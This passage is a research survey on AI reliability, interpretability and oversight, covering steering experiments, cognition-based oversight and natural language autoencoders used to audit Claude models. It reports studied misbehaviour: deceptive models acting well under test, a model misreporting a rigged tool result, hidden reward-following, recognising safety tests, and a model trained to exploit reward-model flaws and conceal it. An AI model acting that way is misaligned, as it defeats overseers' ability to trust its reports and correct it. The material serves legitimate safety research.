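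The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". In February 2026, RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, objected to this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing that coherence stayed the same or improved in most of the experiments on model size. Even Gemma 3, one of the clearer exceptions, became more coherent on four of the five groups of questions.

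Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how much weight each experiment gets. Two of the three main kinds of evidence, the survey and the synthetic optimiser, showed a clear link between intelligence and incoherence, while the results for language models were mixed. But the first two are weak evidence about large language models, because only 11 people did the survey's ranking and the largest synthetic model was thousands of times smaller than Qwen3-32B. The mixed results from language models are the most relevant. In the revised version of their blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" and call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding.

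### What inconsistent errors say about goals

Hägele and colleagues present their results as some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They also argue that researchers should worry relatively more about training models towards badly chosen goals, since a model can learn those reliably.

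Critics disputed whether benchmark errors reveal a model's goals. RobertM pointed out that a model can be consistently wrong because it isn't capable of being right. A model that always gives the same wrong birth year for an author is biased, but it need not have a wrong goal. Similarly, the smallest synthetic optimisers failed because they couldn't follow the steps, not because they had a different target. This is a strong objection to treating bias on these benchmarks as a measure of misalignment.

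RobertM also argued that the paper assumes away deceptive models, which behave well while people are testing them. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, because a deceptive model would consistently produce an outcome its developers don't want, which is what bias means. But researchers will find that bias only if they test the model in situations where it acts on its hidden goal, whatever share of its ordinary errors is random.

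One commenter, David Johnston, argued that variance might still matter because a highly capable system with a wrong goal should usually know the best way to achieve it, and so should fail in the same way each time. A system that often makes mistakes in new situations has no reason to fail consistently. Random failures would then be evidence against competent pursuit of a wrong goal, although Johnston called the paper's evidence about much more capable AI "extremely weak". Another commenter objected that inconsistency can be good strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses at random is hard to beat. The decomposition could count those random choices as noise.

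Mistakes can count as bias as well as variance, so the result is not obvious from the fact that models make more mistakes on harder tasks, as a further objection claimed. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence (the random share of the error) equals the success rate, so it falls as the test gets harder. In the software experiment, both the error and its random share rose with the number of actions, which does not follow from the definition.

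Hägele and colleagues also argue from theory that coherent goal pursuit is hard to produce, because only a vanishingly small share of possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal. RobertM replied, with the help of an answer from Claude, that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and developers have trained many of those. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison and said that developers have to work hard for every such property. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect models to learn the right goal before they learn to pursue goals competently.

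Some of the disagreement came from the word "incoherence", Hägele and colleagues' original name for their measure. In a reply to RobertM, one of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The measure does not cover how many errors a model makes or whether its errors within a single run have anything in common.

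### The amount of variance and its share

RobertM described a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It hardly ever fails, but it is highly incoherent by this definition because almost all of its error is random. Whether incoherence falls as models improve therefore depends on whether it is measured by the amount of variance or by variance's share of the error.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure of the amount. They run an agent several times on each task, estimate its success rate p, and define outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time at all of them. For an agent with the same success rate on every task, the two measures compare like this:

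| Success rate | Variance | Outcome consistency | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

As this agent improves, it becomes more reliable, but a growing share of its remaining error is random. An AI company could therefore train agents that work reliably for longer without making their errors more coherent in the sense used by Hägele and colleagues.

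Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in agents' reliability. Their reliability score is broad and includes how well agents cope with changed conditions and predict their own success.

There is also evidence that strong models often make consistent errors. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions that required searching for and combining facts, and ran each model ten times per question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 81.5% of runs. If it had been equally likely to be right on every question, taking the majority answer of three runs would have raised its accuracy to about 91%. Majority voting actually raised it to only 82.2%, so most of its errors must have been on questions that it usually got wrong. These runs took only about five steps on average,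 and Hägele and colleagues also found more consistent errors on shorter tasks.

Mehta reports that 61% of Claude's errors were "consistent-wrong", compared with 25% for the weaker Llama 3.1 70B. These are errors on questions where the model used at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs. Claude was this consistent on 78% of all questions and Llama on 31%. For each model, the share of errors that were consistent-wrong was about four fifths of the share of all questions that were consistent, so the difference between the models mostly reflects Claude's steadier behaviour, whether it was right or wrong. Some of the errors were also correct answers that the automatic scoring rejected because the wording was slightly different.

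### Which errors a strategy reading can reveal

If a model consistently chooses a bad strategy, a strategy probe can reveal the problem before the model fails, provided that someone knows the strategy is bad. For example, the base version of Gemma-2-2B planned a faulty formula for the tetrahedral numbers. But some consistent errors would not appear in a strategy reading. For instance, a model that always fails to carry in a certain multiplication may still be following a good method.

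For random errors, the important question is whether the strategy changes between runs. The variance in a model's answers is the sum of two parts:

variance = variance between strategies + average variance within each strategy

The model that answers 3 or −3 when the right answer is 0 has an error-incoherence of 1 whether the variation comes from its choice of method or from random slips. If one method always gives 3 and another always gives −3, a perfect strategy probe can predict every answer. If the model always uses the same method and slips at random in one direction or the other, the probe can't tell the runs apart. Hägele and colleagues measured only the models' answers and results, so their findings don't show which part of the variance grows with longer reasoning.

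*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gives some evidence about the two parts. It examined 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks in which agents called software tools. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details they entered. Runs were more likely to succeed when the choice and order of tools were more consistent, while variation in the details had no clear relationship with success. On these tasks, an observer who knew only which tools an agent was about to use would have missed a lot of mostly harmless variation.

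By contrast, when Sinha and colleagues gave models long sums, every run had the same plan, so all the variation in the results came from carrying it out. A single wrong digit made the total wrong.

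## What happens when the strategy or the internal state is changed

If a model's strategy decides whether it succeeds, then changing the strategy should change the success rate by a predictable amount. Take the earlier example of a model that succeeds 70% of the time with strategy A and 60% of the time with strategy B, and chooses A in 90% of its runs. If researchers could make it use A every time, then

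change in success = (increase in A's share of runs) × (difference in success rates) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Complete control over the strategy would raise the success rate from 69% to 70%, a difference far too small to detect in a test on 500 problems. Making the model always use B would lower the success rate by 9 points. Both figures assume that a strategy works as well when researchers impose it as when the model chooses it, and that the intervention doesn't otherwise harm the model's work.

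An experiment of this kind therefore needs two separate measurements: how often the intervention changed the strategy, and what happened to the answers.

### Steering five reasoning strategies

In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made both measurements on two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-Llama). They tried to control five strategies: restating the problem, planning the next steps, backtracking, checking a result in a different way, and trying out an assumption.

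Like Nainani and colleagues, they used a sparse autoencoder to break activations down into features, in this case 65,536 of them for the model's last layer. Each feature is a direction that researchers can add to the activations. They chose a feature for each strategy in two stages:

1. They listed words typical of the strategy, such as "another" and "approach" for checking in a different way. They kept a feature only if at least two of the ten tokens it promoted most were on the list. Across all five strategies, this left 143 features for R1-Llama and 357 for Qwen3-8B.
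2. They added each remaining feature to the model's activations while it continued 50 unfinished solutions. GPT-4o judged whether the next 512 tokens showed more of the strategy than an unsteered continuation did, and the feature that succeeded most often became the control vector.

On new problems, steering increased the use of the intended strategy in 76% of cases on AIME competition problems and 87% on GPQA science questions. A simpler vector, the difference between average activations with and without the strategy, did so in 62% and 72% of cases, respectively. The method worked least well for the strategy of trying out assumptions, succeeding in 41% of cases for R1-Llama on AIME.

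Fang and colleagues did not test random features for comparison. Any change to the text could add an extra instance of a strategy by chance, so some of these successes may not reflect control by the features. But the features did more than promote certain words. In one example, raising the probability of words like "another" made the model write "let me check m=another value" and carry on as before, while the feature made it look for a different approach.

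To find out whether a change of strategy could correct mistakes, the researchers collected responses with wrong answers, added the word "wait" to make the model keep thinking, and steered what it wrote next. A small separate network chose the feature for each problem. It had learned from other problems which features led to right answers. The table shows how many wrong answers the models corrected:

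| Model | Benchmark | Wrong answers | Corrected by more thinking | Corrected with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama | MATH500 | 495 | 21% | 33% |
| R1-Llama | AIME 2025 | 163 | 1% | 6% |
| R1-Llama | GPQA | 878 | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 141 | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 73 | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 641 | 5% | 12% |

The paper calls the average gain of 7 percentage points an improvement in accuracy, but it is a share of the wrong answers only. R1-Llama got 495 of its 4,000 MATH500 responses wrong, so correcting another 12% of those would raise its overall accuracy by about 1.5 points. For Qwen3-8B, the overall gain would be about 0.2 points.

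Even these gains would be smaller if steering spoiled some right answers, and the experiment didn't test whether it does. In practice, people often don't know which answers are wrong, so they would have to steer some right ones too.

A smaller experiment tested the opposite change by subtracting the checking feature from R1-Llama's activations. On AIME 2024, this reduced the number of checks per response from 13 to 9. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of only one problem out of 30.

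### Correcting missed hazards in a clinical task

Researchers can also try to push a model's activations towards those that normally accompany success, instead of choosing a strategy for it. Basu, Patel and colleagues tried this in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), using 400 short medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B identified 65 of the hazards (45%), but a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

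The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, and the model classified 70% correctly. The paper reports a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behavior, but that figure means little because it is the difference between an AUROC and a detection rate, which are different kinds of measure.

Part of the remaining gap comes from how the researchers scored the model. Their software looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed similar advice that was worded differently. With a better version of the software, the model's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%.

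The probe's task was also easier than it looks. A doctor wrote half of the cases, and two thirds of those contained hazards. The other half came from real patient encounters, and only 6% of those contained hazards. A probe that detected only which half a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual probe already scored 0.96 at the model's first layer, so much of its success may have come from the wording of the cases. It was also trained on doctors' labels, which the model did not have.

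Basu and colleagues tested four ways of correcting the missed hazards. The first used Steerling-8B, a model with a layer of 33,732 named concepts that people can adjust directly. The other three used Qwen: one raised sparse-autoencoder features associated with hazards, and two added the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards, at neighbouring layers. The table includes the random controls:

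| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: random features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: difference added at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: difference added at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
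| Qwen: difference added at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: difference added at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling result looks like an effect of disturbing the model in general. Setting the hazard concepts to zero worked best, though this should if anything have made the model miss more hazards, and changing random concepts worked about as well.

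Changing the sparse-autoencoder features had no effect at all, which is harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But they had trained the autoencoder on only about 63,000 tokens, and an average of 1,455 features were active at once, so it may not have isolated any features specific to hazards.

Adding the difference between detected and missed hazards to the model's internal state had a real effect when the researchers added enough of it. At strength 5 and layer 23, it corrected ten more missed hazards than it lost detected ones, while the random direction lost six more than it corrected. Even the best result left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected, although the researchers had calculated the direction from the same cases. The counts leave out the harmless cases, so they would not show any extra false alarms the steering may have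 caused.

Experiments on two small models and one task, with changes only to single layers, are too narrow to support the paper's suggestion that these failures point to fundamental limits on steering.

### Steering towards correct reasoning

A larger search for a useful direction also failed, in a much smaller model. For *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter transformer on a number puzzle they call ChainSearch. The model is given six numbers and combines two at a time until it reaches a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, for example, it can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. It writes down every step and can return to an earlier one. It solved 71% of the test puzzles.

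Early in a solution, probes could predict better than chance whether the final answer would be right. Their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end, which is unsurprising because the text contains most of the answer by then.

The researchers tested three kinds of steering direction: the weights of a probe, the difference between average activations in right and wrong solutions, and a vector optimised directly to make a correct final answer more likely. The model was small enough for them to try many combinations of layer, position and strength. They chose the settings on separate problems, then compared steered and unsteered solutions to 256 or 512 test problems.

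None of the directions helped consistently. When the researchers steered the model's attention heads on 256 problems, the optimised vector at best improved five answers and worsened three, and the difference of averages at best improved five and worsened four. Probe weights applied to all 22 available heads improved three and worsened seven. The model would normally fail about 74 of these problems, so even the best intervention fixed only about 7% of the failures. In a further test on 512 problems, applying the steering more often changed more answers, but mainly for the worse.

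These tests are large enough to rule out a big improvement but not one of a percentage point or two. The optimised vector was also at a disadvantage because Nwadike and colleagues trained it to make the right answer more likely after a search that the model had already written. To solve a new puzzle, the model has to search differently, and a vector that makes the right final answer more likely may not help with that.

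The model may also contain this information without using it, like the rhymes that probes decoded at the line break in Qwen3-32B.

### Making a model more confident

Confidence is easier to steer than correctness, and it affects whether a model accepts an answer or keeps checking it, a choice the model makes repeatedly. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in three 32-billion-parameter models in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. In 84% to 89% of responses, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it typically proposed that answer five to nine times before stopping.

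After each proposal, the researchers had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings to get a confidence direction. When they added this direction from the middle of a response onwards, the models made 4.2 fewer further proposals on average and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens. When they subtracted it, the models made 4.8 more proposals and wrote 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

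When steering began at the first token, the accuracy of Olmo 3 32B on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, compared with 79.2% when steering began after 5,000 tokens. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence makes the model commit to steps it should have reconsidered.

The AIME result alone is weak evidence for this, because the drop is only six answers out of 120 and its 95% interval runs from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 2.5. Olmo's average loss of 2.3 points over five benchmarks is more reliable, because its interval excludes zero. The timing explanation is less certain. In a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, AIME accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.8% with early steering and to 58.3% with delayed steering.

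Cheng and colleagues also looked at points where Olmo had proposed a wrong answer but was able to find the right one, judging by its other attempts, and at points where it had proposed a right answer but sometimes ended with a wrong one. Steering from those points had these effects:

| Steering | Wrong proposals later corrected | Right proposals later lost |
|---|---|---|
| Less confident | 18% | 9% |
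| None | 16% | 7% |
| More confident | 11% | 4% |

The numbers are small, with fewer than 70 points of each kind, but the pattern would explain why accuracy changed so little. More confidence makes the model keep its answer, right or wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy largely cancel.

### Moving activations from reasoning into a direct answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, ranging from arithmetic to film recommendations. Each model answered every question twice, once with written reasoning and once after being told to give only the answer.

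The researchers recorded the activations at each token of the reasoning. They then copied the activations from one token, at a single layer, into the direct-answer run just before the model began to answer. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning.

On average, 17% of these transplants in Llama and 28% in Qwen led to the right answer. Without a transplant, Llama answered 46% of the questions correctly and Qwen 52%, so transplants lowered accuracy on average. But for more than 95% of the questions, at least one transplant led to the right answer.

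With about 200 attempts per question, some must have succeeded by luck, especially on yes-or-no questions. Luck is a poor explanation for the results on the multi-step arithmetic task, where only 0.4% of Llama's direct answers were right but 11% of the transplants worked.

Mehrafarin and Konstas then built a direction for each question from the transplants that had worked and those that had failed:

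d = (mean of activations that worked) − 0.5 × (mean of activations that failed)

They rotated the direct-answer run's activations to point along d, once, before the model wrote anything. Average accuracy over the 25 tasks was as follows:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer with the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
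| Direct answer with the task's average direction | 46% | 50% |

When each question had its own direction, a model wrote about 19 tokens, a tenth as many as with full reasoning. On arithmetic, it often wrote a short calculation. For one question about money, Llama's direct answer was 121, but after the rotation it correctly wrote "$21 + $50 = $71". The rotation seems to have changed the model's strategy from answering immediately to briefly working out the answer.

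The 85% is not directly comparable with the 69% for written reasoning, because the researchers used the correct answers to sort the transplants. On a true-or-false question, the activations that "worked" may be the ones that make the model output "true". This could explain how Llama scored 100% on true-or-false logic expressions while generating only three tokens.

Nobody has yet found these directions without using the correct answers. The average direction for a task gave no improvement, and neither did a predictor trained to estimate the direction from the prompt. A probe could identify which transplants would work on new questions from the same task, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. A fairer test would use that probe, instead of the correct answers, to choose the activations.

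### Which interventions show that strategy matters

The clearest evidence that strategy affects success comes from the two prompts Mehrafarin and Konstas started with, which differ mainly in whether they ask the model to reason in steps. The researchers compared both prompts on every question, without using the answers to choose between them. Asking for steps raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K word problems from 9% to 85% but lowered it on film recommendations from 63% to 53%, so whether it helps depends on the task. The earlier experiment in which a misleading written plan lowered LLaDA's accuracy is also evidence that strategy affects success.

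The corrections by Fang and colleagues suggest that finer changes of strategy can also help, but their experiment did not test whether steering towards a randomly chosen strategy would correct as many wrong answers. If it did, the benefit would come from disturbing the model's first line of thought rather than from choosing a better strategy.

Confidence steering reliably changed how often the models rechecked their answers but had little effect on how many they got right, so it mainly shows that the behaviour can be changed. Suppressing R1-Llama's checks also mainly shows this, because the fall in accuracy was too small to interpret.

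The directions used in the clinical and ChainSearch experiments represented success or failure instead of a particular approach. The results are evidence against using a correctness probe to control the model, but they don't show whether a different strategy would have solved the same problems.

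## Oversight that judges a model's intent

Some researchers want to read a model's strategy to check whether the model is trying to do what people asked, even though the strategy is often a poor guide to whether its work will be right. If the model isn't trying to do what people asked, they want to know even when its work looks fine.

### Trying and succeeding

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. By this definition, an AI that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it mistakenly believed the person liked apples. Better information about the person's tastes would make it more useful but no more aligned.

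Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear how to apply a word like "intention" to an AI. Knowing a system's training objective isn't enough to establish what it intends. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but that doesn't mean people are trying to achieve it. Reading a system's strategy may not reveal its intent either. A coding agent that is about to delete a failing test may be trying to fool a grader, or it may have misread an instruction to tidy up. An intent audit has to tell these cases apart, and identifying the agent's next action isn't enough to do that.

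Supporters of the definition argue that motivation is the more urgent half of the problem. An AI that is trying to help will make mistakes, but supporters think these are much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Such an AI could also help people work out what they want, and avoid drastic, irreversible actions until then.

Critics reply that well-meant mistakes can be catastrophic too. An AI that is trying to help might give people new powers faster than their moral judgement can adapt, invent something far more addictive than social media, or persuade them of a false moral view with a very good argument. A rule against irreversible harm may not prevent such mistakes, because an AI that is very unsure what people value can't tell which changes would be harmful. Christiano himself lists building an unaligned AI among the mistakes that an aligned AI might make.

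Christiano later agreed that a definition is a bad way to decide which research matters most, but still found it useful to discuss the two problems separately. Motivation still matters, but the critics' examples show that a powerful system could pass a perfect intent audit and still be dangerous, depending on how often it makes honest mistakes and how much harm each one does.

### Models that look the same from outside

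Developers often judge a model by how highly people rate its output. A bad model can still score well if its work contains faults that the evaluators can't spot, or if it behaves well during testing and badly later. Some proposed remedies are meant to make the output more informative, for example by having models debate each other or break their work into steps that people can check.

In 2024, the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks considered the case in which nobody can tell a good model from a bad one by its behaviour. The remaining option is what he calls cognition-based oversight, which judges models by whether their internal processing is as intended.

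Marks made the problem precise by reducing it to classifiers. Two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, agree on all the data an overseer has:

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every available x

Two classifiers give identical outputs on the available data but disagree on some of the inputs they will later receive, and one of them is more accurate on those inputs. The overseer has to work out which one without any labelled examples on which they disagree. Comparing their outputs on the available data can't help, but the overseer can record both classifiers' activations.

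### A classifier that had learned gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) solved a simple version of this problem, with one suspect classifier instead of two. Their training set contained only short professional biographies of male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every example right by detecting either profession or gender. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters.

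To find out what the classifier had learned, they proceeded as follows:

1. They extracted features from Pythia's activations with sparse autoencoders.
2. They estimated how much the classifier's performance on the training data would change if they set each feature to zero. This left 67 influential features.
3. They read the passages that activated each feature most strongly and looked at the words it promoted. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, and these features seemed to concern gender.
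4. They set those 55 features to zero.

They then tested the classifier on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The original classifier identified the profession correctly in 61.9% of these biographies, but its output matched the person's gender in 87.4%. Removing the 55 features raised its accuracy on profession to 88.5%, and then retraining the linear classifier on the same biased data raised it to 93.1%. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0%.

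The original figure of 61.9% hides how uneven the errors were. Let a be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, who fit the pattern in the training data, and b the accuracy on female professors and male nurses, who don't. For people who don't fit, a wrong answer about profession is one that matches their gender. So

accuracy on profession = (a + b) / 2

match with gender = (a + 1 − b) / 2

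Solving these for a and b gives the last two columns of the table:

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | People who fit the pattern | People who don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| Gender features removed | 88.5% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The original classifier was wrong about three quarters of the female professors and male nurses and almost none of the others. Anyone who had read its features could have predicted this before testing it on either group. On the balanced set, a forecast that it would fail on every female professor and male nurse would have had an AUROC of about 0.90. In the earlier example with strategies A and B, perfect knowledge of the strategy gave an AUROC of only 0.52.

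Reading the strategy worked so well here because the error was systematic. The classifier applied the same faulty method to every biography, and the method failed for an easily identified group of people. The method also had very few steps where it could go wrong in execution. Predicting the failure also required knowing that gender is the wrong basis for judging someone's profession.

The researchers' judgement about the features was as good as labelled data. When they instead used labels from the balanced set to choose the 55 features most responsible for detecting gender, removing those features also gave 88.5%. Doing the same with 55 neurons gave only 75.5%, and the neurons were nearly impossible to interpret.

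One reader objected that the experiment was easier than the problem Marks had posed. The researchers had interpreted the features using passages from a large general collection of text, which presumably included some female professors and male nurses. Marks expected that the training biographies alone would have been enough, since some features responded only to female pronouns. Those biographies could not rule out a feature that responds to "she" only when it refers to a nurse, but Marks thought this too odd to worry about. Marks accepted that such possibilities might be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviour.

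Later work has improved on the demonstration. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general-purpose autoencoders with specialised ones, which raised the lowest accuracy among the four groups from 76.0% to 88.5%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer features and much less computing time. Both papers used the same biographies, so they don't test whether the approach works when the unwanted features are harder to recognise.

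### "True" and "true according to smart humans"

Marks doubted that it would. Suppose one classifier judges whether statements are true, and another judges whether smart humans would think them true. The two classifiers agree on every statement that people can check and disagree on some that people get wrong.

Marks expected that researchers could still find the influential features but would fail to interpret them. Researchers interpret a feature mostly from the text that activates it and the words it promotes. A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans" would respond to the same checkable statements, so researchers might be unable to tell them apart. Choosing between the two features would then be as hard as choosing between the two classifiers.

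Marks suggested that researchers could understand a feature by its role in the network's calculations, including how it interacts with other features. They could also look for problems in which unwanted features are easy to recognise, as the gender features were. For instance, it would be a warning sign if a classifier's verdict on a statement depended on a feature representing how smart the asker is.

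There may be cases that no amount of interpretation can solve. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from a research group that works on the theory of alignment, illustrates this with a test for prime numbers. The Fermat test picks a number a smaller than n and checks whether

aⁿ = a (mod n),

that is, whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a. So do a few numbers that aren't prime, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. People who had only this test could not use it to tell 561 from a prime, even if they understood every step of the calculation.

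In ARC's analogy, an AI predicts that a camera will show smiling people. The prediction may come true because the people are happy or because someone has tampered with the camera, and there may be no efficient way to tell which from the AI's calculations. ARC knows of no clear example of two different mechanisms that nobody can distinguish. Simple tests for primes can mistake other numbers for primes, for instance, but better tests exist. Still, the author gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

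### Turning activations into sentences

Marks now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team. According to *Samuel Marks*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, the team aims to judge AI systems by whether anything about their internal processing is suspicious. Marks also worked on a method for training a model to translate activations into ordinary sentences, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic published the method in May 2026, two months before the Jacobian lens.

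A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only that text and tries to recover the vector. If ĥ is the recovered vector and h̄ the average activation, the quality of the reconstruction is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

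A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both copies on these descriptions, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for writing text that helped the reconstructor, without directly rewarding the text for being true. The score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

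Like the Jacobian lens, an NLA needs no labels, but it can also express how concepts relate.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate why an early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Korean or other languages. In one Russian case, the NLA's text referred to Russian even before the message mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. As with the gender classifier, reading the activations helped to find a systematic cause.

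In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. This response would have passed a check on the number, although the model misreported the tool's output.

The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method for tracing influence through the network supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. An auditor who read only the NLA's text for that token might have reached a more alarming conclusion.

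The researchers could sometimes test a reading by editing it. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The result is good evidence that the text reflected something that influenced the choice, though the behaviour was fragile and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

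Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that Anthropic researchers continued to use NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned.

### Suspected tests and hidden motives

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of such recognition in 26% of problems from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions. The rate in real conversations was below 1%. In the destructive-actions test, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

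These percentages are hard to interpret on their own. The researchers took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if a grader flagged any of the explanations. If each explanation independently had a 0.6% chance of being flagged, about 26% of responses would be counted, because 1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26. Sampling more tokens would raise the figure even if the model stayed the same.

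Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparing conditions, where it changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. The measure can also miss many cases. In a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the NLA detected suspicion less often than it appeared openly in the model's output.

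The researchers also tested whether NLAs help uncover a hidden motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its responses, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind these habits. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

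That is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. An NLA trained on a later layer revealed individual habits but not the motive that connected them. When the auditor could search the text that had taught the model about the flaws, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

NLAs have done better with simpler secrets. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to conceal a word. They applied an NLA to the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word in most cases.

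### False statements

NLAs often make things up. Given the opening of a couplet about a carrot, one produced the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. For the NLA trained on Opus 4.6, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives these rates of accurate claims about the text the model was reading:

| Kind of claim | Accurate |
|---|---|
| General theme | 64% |
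| Named person, place or thing | 28% |
| Specific detail | 24% |

Auditors can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, and they have no guarantee that those claims are any more reliable. Anthropic's researchers put more trust in themes than in details, and in claims that recur at several tokens, which were more often true. They also look for confirmation by other methods, as they did with the rigged tool.

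Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training objective. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but the text can still be wrong about what the activation does, much as a false description can be distinctive enough to pick out a person.

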